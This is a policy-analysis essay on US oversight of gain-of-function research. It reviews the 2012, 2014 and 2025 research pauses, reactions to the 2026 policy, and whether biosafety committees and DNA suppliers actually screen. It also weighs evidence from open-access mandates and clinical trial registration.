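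A vague rule might stop harmless work, including some tuberculosis research. A scientist can study how the bacterium resists an antibiotic by growing it with the drug and looking for genetic changes in the survivors. Those survivors are resistant, and conferring resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes listed in both the May 2025 executive order and the July 2026 policy. The experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it could also do serious damage to society. The scientist may find that idea absurd for a few dishes of a slow-spreading bacterium. But the university's lawyer has to consider the risk of a five-year funding ban if an official disagrees, and has little to lose by advising the scientist to study something else.

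Critics also worry about unexpected results. Under the 2026 policy, a virologist who finds that a mutation may have produced a dangerous virus must stop work and report it. If the result is ambiguous, reporting it will interrupt the work even though the virus may not be dangerous, so the virologist may repeat the experiment a few times before telling anyone.

Strict rules may also move research elsewhere. If a flu laboratory in Wisconsin gives up a project, a laboratory in a country with weaker oversight could take it up. The hazard to the world would be at least as great, and American officials would have less influence over the work.

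Scientists or governments have paused gain-of-function research three times since 2012, and the record of those pauses bears on some of these fears.

### The influenza researchers' moratorium of 2012

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers from several countries announced that they would stop trying to make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals. They included Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose teams had made the virus spread between ferrets. The group planned to stop for 60 days while governments and the public discussed the risks. The moratorium lasted a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

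No government had ordered the pause, and a signatory who broke it would have faced little more than colleagues' disapproval. Yet no breach by a signatory seems to have come to light. Conditions were unusually favorable for peer pressure because few laboratories could do the experiments, and a researcher who continued could hardly have published the results without revealing the breach. Signatories also had a selfish reason to comply, because a scandal might have led to a longer, compulsory ban.

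The H5N1 researchers who had paused their work declared the moratorium over in January 2013. Their letter advised scientists working in the United States or with American funding to wait until the US government had set its conditions. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* dates the release of two documents on the new American policies to 21 February. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) describes other researchers resuming their work at about the same time. For about a month, whether a laboratory was free to restart depended on its location and funding.

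### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The US government called the next pause on 17 October 2014, a few months after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories. Under the terms in its question-and-answer document (U.S. Government, 2014), agencies would release no new money for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, the SARS virus or the related MERS virus more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. The government stopped such work under existing contracts, but for existing grants it asked for a "voluntary pause".

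Grantees had good reason to agree. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) states that the pause covered continuation funding as well as new awards, so a researcher who carried on would probably have lost the next instalment. On the day the pause was announced, Kawaoka said he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments already under way, according to NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014).

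NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the researchers in charge to assess whether the pause applied. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, put the total at 21 studies, ten of which had later received money through case-by-case exemptions. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports these figures. To grant an exemption, the head of the funding agency was supposed to find in writing that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Nearly half the studies passed, so either the pause had stopped a lot of urgent work or officials applied the test generously, perhaps because they thought the pause too broad. Defenders can reply that it makes sense to stop all the doubtful work first and decide afterwards which projects can resume.

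Of the eleven remaining studies, "a handful" on influenza and MERS were still awaiting a decision from officials in December 2017, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Researchers may have dropped or redesigned the others.

The White House also encouraged scientists without federal money to stop voluntarily, but it had no power to make them, as Motherboard pointed out at the time. There seems to be no public count of how many joined, or of how many were doing such experiments, so this part of the pause is no evidence for or against voluntary restraint. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a prominent critic of the experiments, argued in 2017 that the moratorium should extend to privately funded work, which suggests he didn't think a request was enough.

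Officials had expected their review to take 12 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished its recommendations in June 2016. The assessment compared the risks of different experiments but could not estimate their absolute size, because basic data on laboratory accidents were missing. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued a framework with eight criteria for funding such research. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University said he wished he had seen the framework working before the moratorium ended.

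During the pause, Kawaoka's team kept working on bird flu without live virus and identified mutations that help the virus's copying enzyme function in mammalian cells. Once the pause was over, he planned to propose testing how the same mutations affected viral replication. Supporters of pauses could argue that this one pushed a leading laboratory towards safer methods, though critics could reply that it only delayed the riskier experiment.

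### The suspensions of 2025

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 led to the third pause. In a notice of 18 June, NIH gave universities until 30 June to review their ongoing research and report any NIH-supported project that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH would suspend those projects and consider no requests for exceptions. It would end support for such work by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight.

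NIH also chose projects itself. According to an NIH social media post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's leadership asked staff at NIAID, its institute for infectious diseases, to identify projects that could fall under the definition. The staff shortened the list to the projects they judged dangerous, but Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate and described the pause as temporary until a final decision under the new policy.

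Two sources support the press figure of about 40 suspended projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, put the total at more than 40 and identified at least 22 tuberculosis awards in its own review. In 2026 NIH said that 40 projects remained suspended, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of a report in *Science* (2026), which also says that about half involved tuberculosis. Memoli had sent the White House a list of 172 more awards for possible suspension. NIH later suspended at least a few more studies, but it is unclear how many were on that list.

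Twelve of the tuberculosis awards were on the list because of the order's clause on drug resistance. Treatment Action Group argues that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to investigate how the bacterium evades drugs or the immune system, and that others were meant to weaken it. Citing *The Washington Post*, the group adds that Memoli's list included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. That would be about half the suspended tuberculosis work. It also suggests that the reviewers had left some of the others on their own shorter list, and so may not have thought all of them harmless.

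| | 2012 moratorium | 2014 funding pause | 2025 suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | 39 flu researchers | The White House | The president, by executive order |
| Whom it bound | The signatories, by their word alone | Researchers with federal money; others received a request | Researchers with federal money |
| What stopped | Work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | 21 studies, ten of them later exempted | About 40 NIH projects, with no exceptions |
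| Who complied | Apparently all signatories | Apparently federally funded researchers; unknown for others | NIH withheld the money itself |
| Planned length | 60 days | 12 months | Until a new policy, due in 120 days |
| Actual length | One year | Three years and two months | Still in force in July 2026 |
| How it ended | The researchers declared it over | A new federal review framework | Must await agency guidance and a review body |

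Each pause lasted at least three times as long as planned. The 2025 pause ran over first because the policy was late and then because the agencies' guidance was, and that guidance still seems to have been missing in late November 2026. A young researcher on a two-year contract may be out of a job by the time a suspension that NIH called temporary ends.

### Obeying a pause and keeping up a duty to screen

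As far as anyone can tell, researchers bound by the pauses mostly obeyed them. That is weak evidence that they would comply with a continuing duty to screen. During a pause, a funder knows whether it has released the money, and a researcher only has to avoid certain experiments. A duty to screen requires the researcher to consider whether each new result changes the risk, and officials may never find out if the researcher stops doing so after a year.

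In May 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that later lost its federal funding, told NIH that its collaborators in Wuhan, China, had already built new viruses by combining parts of different SARS-like coronaviruses, and proposed testing how well these viruses infected cells and animals. NIH managers sent the proposal to an internal committee that decided which studies fell under the 2014 gain-of-function pause. The committee let the work proceed, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

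NIH required EcoHealth to stop and report at once if any of the new viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. Five years later, in 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice infected with one of these viruses became sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. Whether the pause applied was decided once, on paper, before the experiments began, but the duty to report depended on someone in the project noticing an unexpected result and recognizing that it mattered.

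Applying a pause also takes some judgement, as the dispute over NIAID's list shows, but officials made most of the difficult decisions in 2025. Under the 2026 policy, researchers and universities again make the first decision, so the fact that earlier pauses ran smoothly is weak evidence of how well the policy will work.

### Reactions to the July 2026 policy

ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, responded the day after NIH announced the policy. It supports "robust" oversight in principle but objects that the definitions are broad, the penalty for violations is high, and the line between "dangerous" and "potential" dangerous research is ambiguous (ASM, 2026). The society expects the ban to leave the country less prepared for infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, was more positive about the international rules, which he saw as a step towards holding other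 countries to American standards. Within the United States, he would rather see investment in facilities and training than prohibitions, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher. SEJ quotes her calling the policy "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. In the fuller account that Huxiu translates, she points out that scientists often can't predict an experiment's results, which is why they run it.

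The policy's text only partly supports her objection. The U.S. government's definition of "potential" excludes outcomes that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely", so a scientist doesn't have to foresee every result. But the policy also allows penalties for failing to recognise dangerous research that nobody anticipated, and her objection is much stronger on that point.

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, gave the executive order cautious support in 2025, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He thinks the new policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", and shares Gronvall's concern that uncertainty will block work with almost no risk of causing disease. His view carries particular weight because he has long wanted stricter controls. He also raises a possibility that ASM leaves out, that vague wording could let dangerous experiments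 through.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the policy as strong and transparent oversight. In his NIH statement, he asked scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, whether or not it falls into a high-risk category. He also argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own projects, because an independent body would review the doubtful ones. Independent review addresses the complaint about biased reviewers, but the reviewers still need a clear definition to apply.

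Some supporters blame the critics for the confusion. In *More ASM propaganda*, Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter controls, accuses ASM of deliberately conflating ordinary and dangerous gain-of-function work. It is right that listing the benefits of ordinary genetic experiments does not justify making a pandemic virus. In 2025, however, NIH itself suspended projects that its own staff had judged not to be dangerous.

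### Evidence that harmless research has stopped

The 2025 suspensions are the best evidence that a broad definition can halt low-risk work. Besides the disputed tuberculosis studies, they included projects that studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the pathogens directly. In a letter to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) said that stop-work orders had covered methods that had been standard in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years. The letter represents people who wanted their funding restored, but its complaint about breadth matches NIH's own account of how it compiled the list.

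A supporter could answer that tuberculosis is a poor example of a harmless subject. The disease killed 1.3 million people in a year, by Treatment Action Group's own figure, and a strain that no drug could treat would be a serious danger even if it spread slowly. That is a good reason to review experiments that might create such a strain, but a less convincing one for suspending a study of how existing strains survive treatment, unless the study would also make them harder to treat.

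In these cases a government agency stopped the work. Critics of the 2026 policy instead predict that researchers and universities will give up harmless experiments before anyone tells them to. So far the evidence for this is mostly expert opinion, because abandoned ideas leave no record and the policy is too new for its effects to appear as a fall in publications.

Counting grant applications would help, but a fall could have several causes. NIAID's leaders have told staff to stop using the phrase "pandemic preparedness", and Memoli ordered a review of grants in that field and in biodefence, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. A virologist who stops applying may fear the gain-of-function rules or may expect NIAID to fund something else. Researchers could compare applications on subjects equally exposed to the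 change in priorities, some close to the policy's definitions and some far from them. If applications fell only on the subjects close to the definitions, the rules would be the more likely cause.

Even perfect data would not settle the whole disagreement, because some supporters want certain experiments to stop. Lipsitch said in 2017 that enhancing viruses had done "almost nothing" to improve preparedness for a pandemic. Someone who agrees with him will count an abandoned virus-enhancement project as a success, while Kawaoka, who considers the work important to public health, will count it as a loss. An abandoned antibody study is a better test of the critics' case, since hardly anyone on either side would want to lose it. NIH seems to accept that needless paperwork is a problem, since it promises in its *Request for Comment* (2026) that its draft biosafety rules will remove "red tape for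 low-risk research".

### Penalties and the reporting of doubtful results

Penalties for hiding a result also give researchers a reason to report it, which qualifies the claim that penalties discourage reporting. Suppose that reporting an ambiguous result would cost a laboratory $300,000 in interrupted work, and that getting caught hiding it would cost $5 million in lost grants. Reporting then has the lower expected cost if the chance of getting caught is above 6%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 3%, so a researcher who has already obtained the result has more reason to report it.

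Once a report is late, the same penalty gives the researcher a reason not to file it. Suppose that in December the virologist realises that a result from June should have gone to NIH. Reporting it now would reveal the delay and might bring the $5 million loss. If the virologist puts the chance of that at 50%, reporting costs $2.8 million on average, and silence costs less unless the chance of getting caught is above 56%. Export control officials reduce this problem by offering lower fines for voluntary disclosure. The 2026 research policy contains no promise of a similar discount, so the critics' warning is most plausible for late reports. A researcher could also avoid the dilemma by not measuring transmissibility, and then nobody would learn whether the virus had become more dangerous.

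No published figures show whether either effect has occurred. The survey by Gillum and colleagues found that far more institutions said they worked with enhanced pathogens than had submitted such work for federal review, but that gap existed before the 2026 penalties. The June 2025 self-review could have provided evidence, because universities knew that NIH would suspend whatever they correctly reported, but NIH does not appear to have published how many projects they reported. Even that number would be hard to interpret, since a university that reported no projects might not have had any.

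A funder could learn more by changing what happens after a report. It could promise a random half of its grantees a decision on ambiguous results within two weeks, with salaries paid in the meantime, while the rest faced the normal suspension. Penalties would be the same for both groups. If the first group reported many more ambiguous results, the normal suspension had probably been discouraging people from reporting.

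### Whether research moves to places with less oversight

In a 2025 letter, ASM warned that the suspensions could drive researchers out of their fields and cause the United States to lose its leadership. However, scientists who leave for cancer research do not make pathogen research more dangerous, and a loss of American leadership does not prove that anyone has moved a risky project abroad. Showing that would require examples of projects that stopped in one place and continued in another with weaker rules, and the critics have not yet produced a count of such projects.

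The earlier pauses offer only weak evidence about whether restrictions drive research elsewhere. In 2013 flu researchers outside the United States were free to restart first, but they had been working there before the moratorium, so this was a difference in timing and not a migration. Fouchier's experience after 2014 counts slightly against the critics. He worked in the Netherlands, beyond the reach of American domestic law, yet the US funding pause put his approved proposals on hold. When the pause ended three years later, he was hoping to resubmit them, so switching to another funder had evidently not been easy, though it might have been easier for a virologist with a wealthy private backer.

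## Whether formal adoption means that screening takes place

People who hold the five views disagree on four questions that evidence can help to settle. The first is how often a committee or published policy leads to actual screening, and the second is how much audits and sanctions add. The other two are whether companies keep their pledges when competitors gain by ignoring them, and whether any rule can reach laboratories and suppliers that take no public money. The first question affects the rest, because a government that only counts committees will believe its rules are working even if the committees do nothing.

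### Symbolic and shallow compliance

In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations such as schools and hospitals adopt the offices and procedures society expects of them because this brings legitimacy, money and protection from blame. These structures often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them separate from it. Managers leave professionals to do their jobs, avoid inspecting the results closely, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. A dean who sees a committee for reviewing pathogen research on the organisation chart may therefore sincerely believe that the university reviews it.

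In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom offered a different explanation in reply to the Chayeses' optimistic account of treaties. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that compliance is high because most treaties are shallow. In the deterrence inequality, C < p × S + R, the burden of complying with a shallow rule, C, is so close to zero that an institution complies even if nobody will punish it for not doing so. A deeper rule raises C, so compliance should fall unless the expected penalty also rises.

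Suppose a university's rules require 100 reviews a year. If Meyer and Rowan are right, an outsider who asks for the records will find few signs of any review. If Downs and his colleagues are right, the outsider will find 100 completed reviews, but nearly all the experiments would have gone ahead in the same form without them. If a funder then asks for more screening, Meyer and Rowan would expect the university to add another committee and carry on as before, while Downs and his colleagues would expect it to start breaking the rules.

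A committee's long run of approvals doesn't prove that its screening is superficial, because biosafety staff may have corrected the plans before the committee saw them.

### What American biosafety committees could show

US biosafety committees are a good test of both explanations. Since 1976, institutions with NIH funding have generally needed a committee's approval for experiments that alter an organism's DNA, and they must show the committee's minutes to anyone who asks.

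In January 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, faxed hundreds of biosafety committees to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) puts the number at 390, but a student newspaper reported 439 at the time.

*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reports that 82% of public universities replied, and that two-thirds of all those asked produced minutes in which the committee reviewed a research plan. Among private universities, 79% replied and 57% of all those asked produced such minutes. So about one in five of the public universities that replied, and more than one in four of the private ones, did not show that their committee had reviewed a research plan. Only 45% of biotechnology companies replied.

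Some of the gaps in the records had innocent explanations. The Medical College of Georgia said it had left research plans out of its minutes to keep its scientists anonymous. Rockefeller University said its committee had reviewed 161 plans between January 2000 and July 2004, but it had minutes from only one meeting because members worked by email. The Medical College of Wisconsin had reviewed 222 plans in three and a half years, but its only documentation was approval letters, which record the committee's decisions but don't show whether anyone discussed the risks.

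Other cases look worse. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii at Manoa sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted writing them from memory to answer Hammond's request. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting, but Field reports that the university supplied minutes from February 2004 and a list of projects approved since 1998. The minutes date from the month after Hammond's fax, so both accounts could be largely right if members had previously approved projects without meeting.

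The Sunshine Project judged that fewer than 5% of committees gave the public an "adequate" level of oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. This rating largely reflected how open the committees were. The group criticized the University of California for editing its minutes too heavily, but accepted that most of its campuses had committees that appeared to operate.

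NIH officials thought that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. On 14 May 2004, 11 days after Hammond first asked NIH to suspend payments to some institutions, NIH's biotechnology office sent committees a memo on how to prepare minutes and give the public access to them (Patterson (2004), in *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*). Tulane and Rockefeller both said their committees began meeting in person after the new guidance. Supporters of the capacity view can cite this as a case where clearer rules were enough, although a complaint that threatened the universities' grants may also have prompted the change.

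The problems continued after 2004. According to Undark, surveys of hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found that many respondents weren't training their members or were approving research without the full committee. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that the relevant experiments reached the committee. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), the summary of a talk at Stanford by the ecologist Margaret Race, reports "serious ongoing problems" in survey data from hundreds of institutions. These findings probably understate the failures, since inactive committees are unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

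At Virginia Tech, the committee apparently did little besides approve research. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined it in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH found that the committee wasn't working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman told Undark that researchers were used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". When he later chaired the committee and told senior colleagues that their plans weren't good enough, some of the conversations became confrontational. Downs and his colleagues would predict this, because researchers had no reason to object to a review until it became a burden.

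### Secretive committees and hired ones

A committee that withholds its minutes may still review research carefully. In October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. None had supplied minutes after six weeks. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. At the three meetings Undark's reporter observed, members questioned the research in detail. On Columbia University's committee, a member from outside the university asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses had adequate procedures to keep them from mixing. The members knew that a journalist was watching, but it's hard to improvise that kind of question for show. The committees that let the reporter in may, however, have been better than the others.

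Counting committees has also become less informative since companies began to supply them. By 2022, three firms together ran more than 1,000 committees, mostly for biotechnology companies and clinics testing gene therapies and similar products. One firm charged about $6,000 a year. Another used a core group of experts who each sat on hundreds of committees, and added local residents to represent the community. A small clinic may well get better advice this way than from its own staff. But a firm known for refusing experiments could lose customers, and the committees contain far fewer than 1,000 independent groups of reviewers.

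### What NIH proposed in August 2026

NIH now wants to make idle committees easier to spot. Since June 2025 it has expected institutions to post their committees' minutes online. By December it also wanted the web address of the minutes, according to the committee minutes of MRIGlobal (2026), a contract research organisation.

The August 2026 draft policy would also prescribe what the minutes contain. In its draft template, NIH (2026) asks committees to record who attended, what each experiment involves, its risks and precautions, the containment level, the reasons for the decision, and the number of votes for and against. Institutions could redact trade secrets and members' home addresses, but not the names of committee members or lead researchers.

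With such minutes, anyone could repeat Hammond's survey without having to request information by fax, and could also check how often a committee changes an experiment. If minutes are missing for years, the committee is probably symbolic. If a committee approves every plan as written, the rule may have little effect, or the plans may not have needed changes. A committee that regularly demands stricter containment or sends plans back is evidently affecting what happens in the laboratory. But an inactive committee could copy the sample wording in NIH's template, so someone would still have to compare a few sets of minutes with what the laboratories do.

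NIH would also make institutions publish every incident report, including reports of accidents too minor to send to the agency. At present, the public can get the reports that NIH holds through freedom of information requests. Published reports could show whether a committee keeps monitoring a project after approving it, but publication might also discourage technicians from reporting minor accidents such as mouse bites.

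Another change in the draft would let one member or a small group approve certain kinds of research for the whole committee, including work with well-characterized cell lines and with unmodified microbes of moderate risk. The current guidelines forbid this, but the surveys found many committees already approving research without a full review. Some of these committees would then count as compliant without changing what they do. The change could still be worthwhile if members spent the time they saved reviewing riskier experiments.

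The comment period ended on 19 October, and NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) gave fall 2026 as the planned date for the final policy. Under the draft, the rules would take effect six months after publication, so they could not apply before spring 2027.

### How many dangerous projects the reviews have found

The health department doesn't publish a total for the projects that universities flagged under the 2014 dual-use policy. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the department's agencies reported on such projects to the White House in December 2024, and NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents listed in the policy between December 2017 and June 2024. The NIH figure gives a rough idea of how many projects universities should have checked.

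The number of projects referred for review under the 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens is public. By July 2025, NIH had referred four to the health department. Three became acceptable for funding after researchers changed them or removed some of the work, and the department did not fund the fourth. All four referrals had consequences, so the review was neither symbolic nor shallow, but it is unclear how many projects should have been referred.

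A count of four may mean that few scientists propose to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous, or that officials and universities missed other cases. Under the framework, agencies were to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found no standard for interpreting that phrase. One official might refer a project with a 10% chance of producing such a pathogen, while another might wait for a 50% chance. The auditors concluded that the department could not be sure it was reviewing all the proposals it should. They recommended a standard, but the department had not adopted one by December 2025. Gillum and colleagues found a gap between reported and reviewed work on enhanced pathogens, which may also point to missed cases.

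The count may also be low because screening worked early. When the review committee at NIAID, the infectious disease institute, decides that a proposal needs the department's review, the researcher can remove the risky part or submit a new proposal. If the researcher drops the experiment at that point, it never appears in the count, even though screening prevented it.

An outside panel could provide better evidence by reading one year's projects with listed agents, without knowing which ones the universities had flagged. There are only 200 to 300, few enough to read them all. If the panel picked out almost the same projects as the universities, a low count would mean that little of the research was dangerous. If it found dozens more, the universities had not been looking hard enough. Two panels should work separately, because if they disagreed with each other as much as with the universities,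 the problem would more likely be the definition than the universities' screening. The panels should also read a sample of work on other potential pandemic viruses, since the 2017 framework wasn't limited to the listed agents. NIAID could also publish how many proposals researchers had changed or withdrawn to avoid a referral.

GAO has made the more modest request that the department publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the precautions taken, and the total number of higher-risk projects. Officials at two of the department's agencies told GAO they supported sharing this kind of general information. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would ensure transparency once a new research policy was in place.

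### What consortium membership predicts about DNA suppliers

DNA screening is the only field here in which researchers have directly tested whether the checks work. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers, including 12 of 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, filled test orders that should have raised concern.

So 24 of the 25 suppliers outside the consortium also filled the orders. Only one company in each group passed, so membership was almost useless for predicting the result. Thirteen members are too few to rule out a real difference, since the true share of members that would pass could be as high as about a third. Even a third would be a poor result for companies that advertise their membership as a sign of security. Members may still do better with other kinds of orders, and membership probably predicts whether a company has a written procedure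 and someone responsible for it.

The consortium has required companies to pass a test only when they join, so membership may be evidence of what a company could do several years ago.

The test result alone can't show whether members skipped checks that the consortium's protocol requires (symbolic compliance) or carried out every check and found no reason to refuse (shallow compliance). The consortium could find out by asking the 12 companies for their screening records on the test orders. It would need to enforce its protocol if checks were missing, or adopt a more demanding one if they were complete.

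### The NeurIPS impact statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to state the broader impact of their work, including ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Researchers with theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. A weak statement alone was not grounds for rejecting a paper.

Most authors complied. For their 2022 study *AI Ethics Statements*, Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from the roughly 1,900 accepted papers. The statements ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs, and authors tended to discuss benefits more readily than harms. The study concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance about what to write.

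This looks more like shallow compliance than symbolic compliance. The conference required only a short text, and authors supplied it, but they usually wrote it after finishing the research, when it was too late to choose a different dataset or drop a risky experiment. Stanford's ethics review, by contrast, took place before researchers received their grants, when they could still change the design.

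In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors had to answer yes, no or not applicable to a question about whether they had discussed potential negative impacts on society. A "no" did not by itself disqualify a paper. The checklist required less writing, which made full compliance easier and less informative. But it included a direct question about harm, whereas in 2020 an author could satisfy the requirement by writing mostly about benefits.

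## Whether audits and sanctions raise compliance

NeurIPS moved all its authors from the statement to the checklist in the same year, which left no comparison group. Most screening regimes also lack one, and many change several rules at once. The July 2026 US research policy changed the definitions and the penalties together, so if universities report more hazardous projects in 2027, nobody will be able to tell which change caused the increase.

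Other fields offer better evidence. Funders have started withholding money to enforce an existing open-access rule, journals have made registration a condition of publishing clinical trials, and researchers in India have changed who chose and paid pollution auditors at randomly selected factories. The comparison with research screening is imperfect because checking whether a paper is online is easier than checking whether a committee judged a virus experiment correctly.

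### Withholding grants over open access

Many funders require researchers to make their papers free to read, either in a public repository or on the journal's website. *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018) compared 12 funders with such rules. Two-thirds of the 1.3 million papers it identified were free to read, according to The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018). The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory adds that compliance was increasing.

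The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had some of the highest compliance rates, at close to 90%. Both withhold money from researchers who don't comply. But both mainly fund biomedical research, which has had a large free repository, PubMed Central, since 2000, so a funder of historians could impose the same penalty and still get a lower rate.

Changes within each funder are more informative. In 2005 the NIH asked researchers to deposit their papers voluntarily, and in the first months it received fewer than 4% of those eligible. The NIH made deposit compulsory in 2008, and compliance eventually levelled off at about 75%. In July 2013 it began delaying the next instalment of a grant if papers were missing. *Nature* reported the following April that compliance had reached 82%. Wellcome had withheld payments 63 times in a year, and its compliance rate had risen from 55%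 in March 2012 to 69%.

Withholding money probably caused some of these increases, since the NIH's compliance rate had stalled before the penalty and rose soon after it. However, neither funder exempted a group of researchers for comparison, and Wellcome was also paying journals' open-access fees. The NIH's largest increase came earlier, when it turned its request into a requirement.

An administrator can check in seconds whether a paper has a repository number, and an author who forgot to deposit the paper can usually do so the same day. A funder could check just as quickly that a biosafety committee had approved an experiment, but not how well the committee had reviewed it.

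### Registering clinical trials

Researchers register a clinical trial by describing it in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins. Registration makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result or change the trial's main question afterwards. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, announced that its members would publish only registered trials. Trials that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 had to be registered in advance, and older ones had to be registered by 13 September that year.

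The number of trials on the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations in a Japanese registry peaked around the same September deadline. This was not a randomized experiment, but it is hard to think of a reason other than the rule for researchers in both countries to register so many trials just then.

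Part of the surge was a backlog of older trials. New registrations in Japan then fell below 40 a month and stayed there until mid-2008, although the health ministry had made registration a condition of its research grants in April 2007. Journals also enforced registration inconsistently. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 finding that 28% of trials in ten leading journals were unregistered.

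Registration has since become normal, though researchers often do it late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials published in gastroenterology and hepatology journals between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 86% of them, but only 69% in advance.

Researchers who register a trial late can often publish it in another journal. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 that had not been properly registered in advance. Of these, 155 (88%) were eventually published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only about one in six openly disclosed the problem.

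*The BMJ* also asked authors whether they had registered in advance. Of 72 late registrants who answered, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, and the 83% rate can't be applied to all authors because everyone in this group had registered late. It is still a bad sign for screening regimes that rely on attestations, because most of these authors did not disclose their late registration.

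### Reporting results under the threat of a fine

Under a 2007 US law, the sponsors of many trials must also post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, enforces the law. Clinical Leader (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 a day.

In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre called compliance "poor, and not improving" and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason. Only 41% of trials had reported results on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020). Including late reports, the total was 64%, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*.

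More recently, FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of trials that very probably fall under the law have no results on the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. These estimates imply that between 70% and 79% of trials have reported. That is higher than the earlier 64%, but the difference may not reflect a real improvement because the estimates use different definitions.

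The FDA rarely takes formal action. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, count 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The list in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* shows no fine for any of the eight. The FDA also rejected a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary notices (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

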